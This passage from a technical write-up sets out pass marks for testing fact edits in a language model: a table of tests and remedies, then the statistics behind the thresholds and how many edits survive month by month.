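| Question that uses the fact | 200 | 150 correct | Add reasoning questions |
| Old answer mentioned first | 200 | 150 correct | Try retrieval, and compare with unedited facts |
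| Facts that should stay the same | 400 | At most 12 more wrong than in the control | Edit fewer weights or add unedited facts to the training data |
| Perplexity on ordinary conversations | 500 conversations | At most 5% above the control | Reduce the size of the edits |
| Working edits lost over three months, edit-first schedule | Up to 200 | At most 18 lost | Switch to editing last |

The 600 rewordings aren't independent, because a weak edit will probably fail on all three rewordings of its fact, so the pass mark counts facts instead of questions. For the 400 unedited facts, the difference to expect from chance depends on how many facts only one of the two models gets right. If there are 20 such facts, chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5, so a difference of 12 is unlikely to be noise.

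The last pass mark is meant to distinguish a monthly loss of 2% from one of 5%. If all 200 edits work at the start and fail independently, a schedule that loses 2% a month passes about 97% of the time, and one that loses 5% passes about 2% of the time. Real failures may cluster, for example when one month's data covers the same subjects as the edits, so the team should also look at each month separately.

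Edits that pass can still fail later in the year. If 2% of the working edits fail each month, $0.98^{12}$, or about 78%, still work after twelve months. At 5% a month, about 54% do. A company that chooses to edit first therefore has to retest every month and repair the edits that fail. If it controls the final release, editing last is the better default, provided that each month's copy passes every test in the table except the last one.
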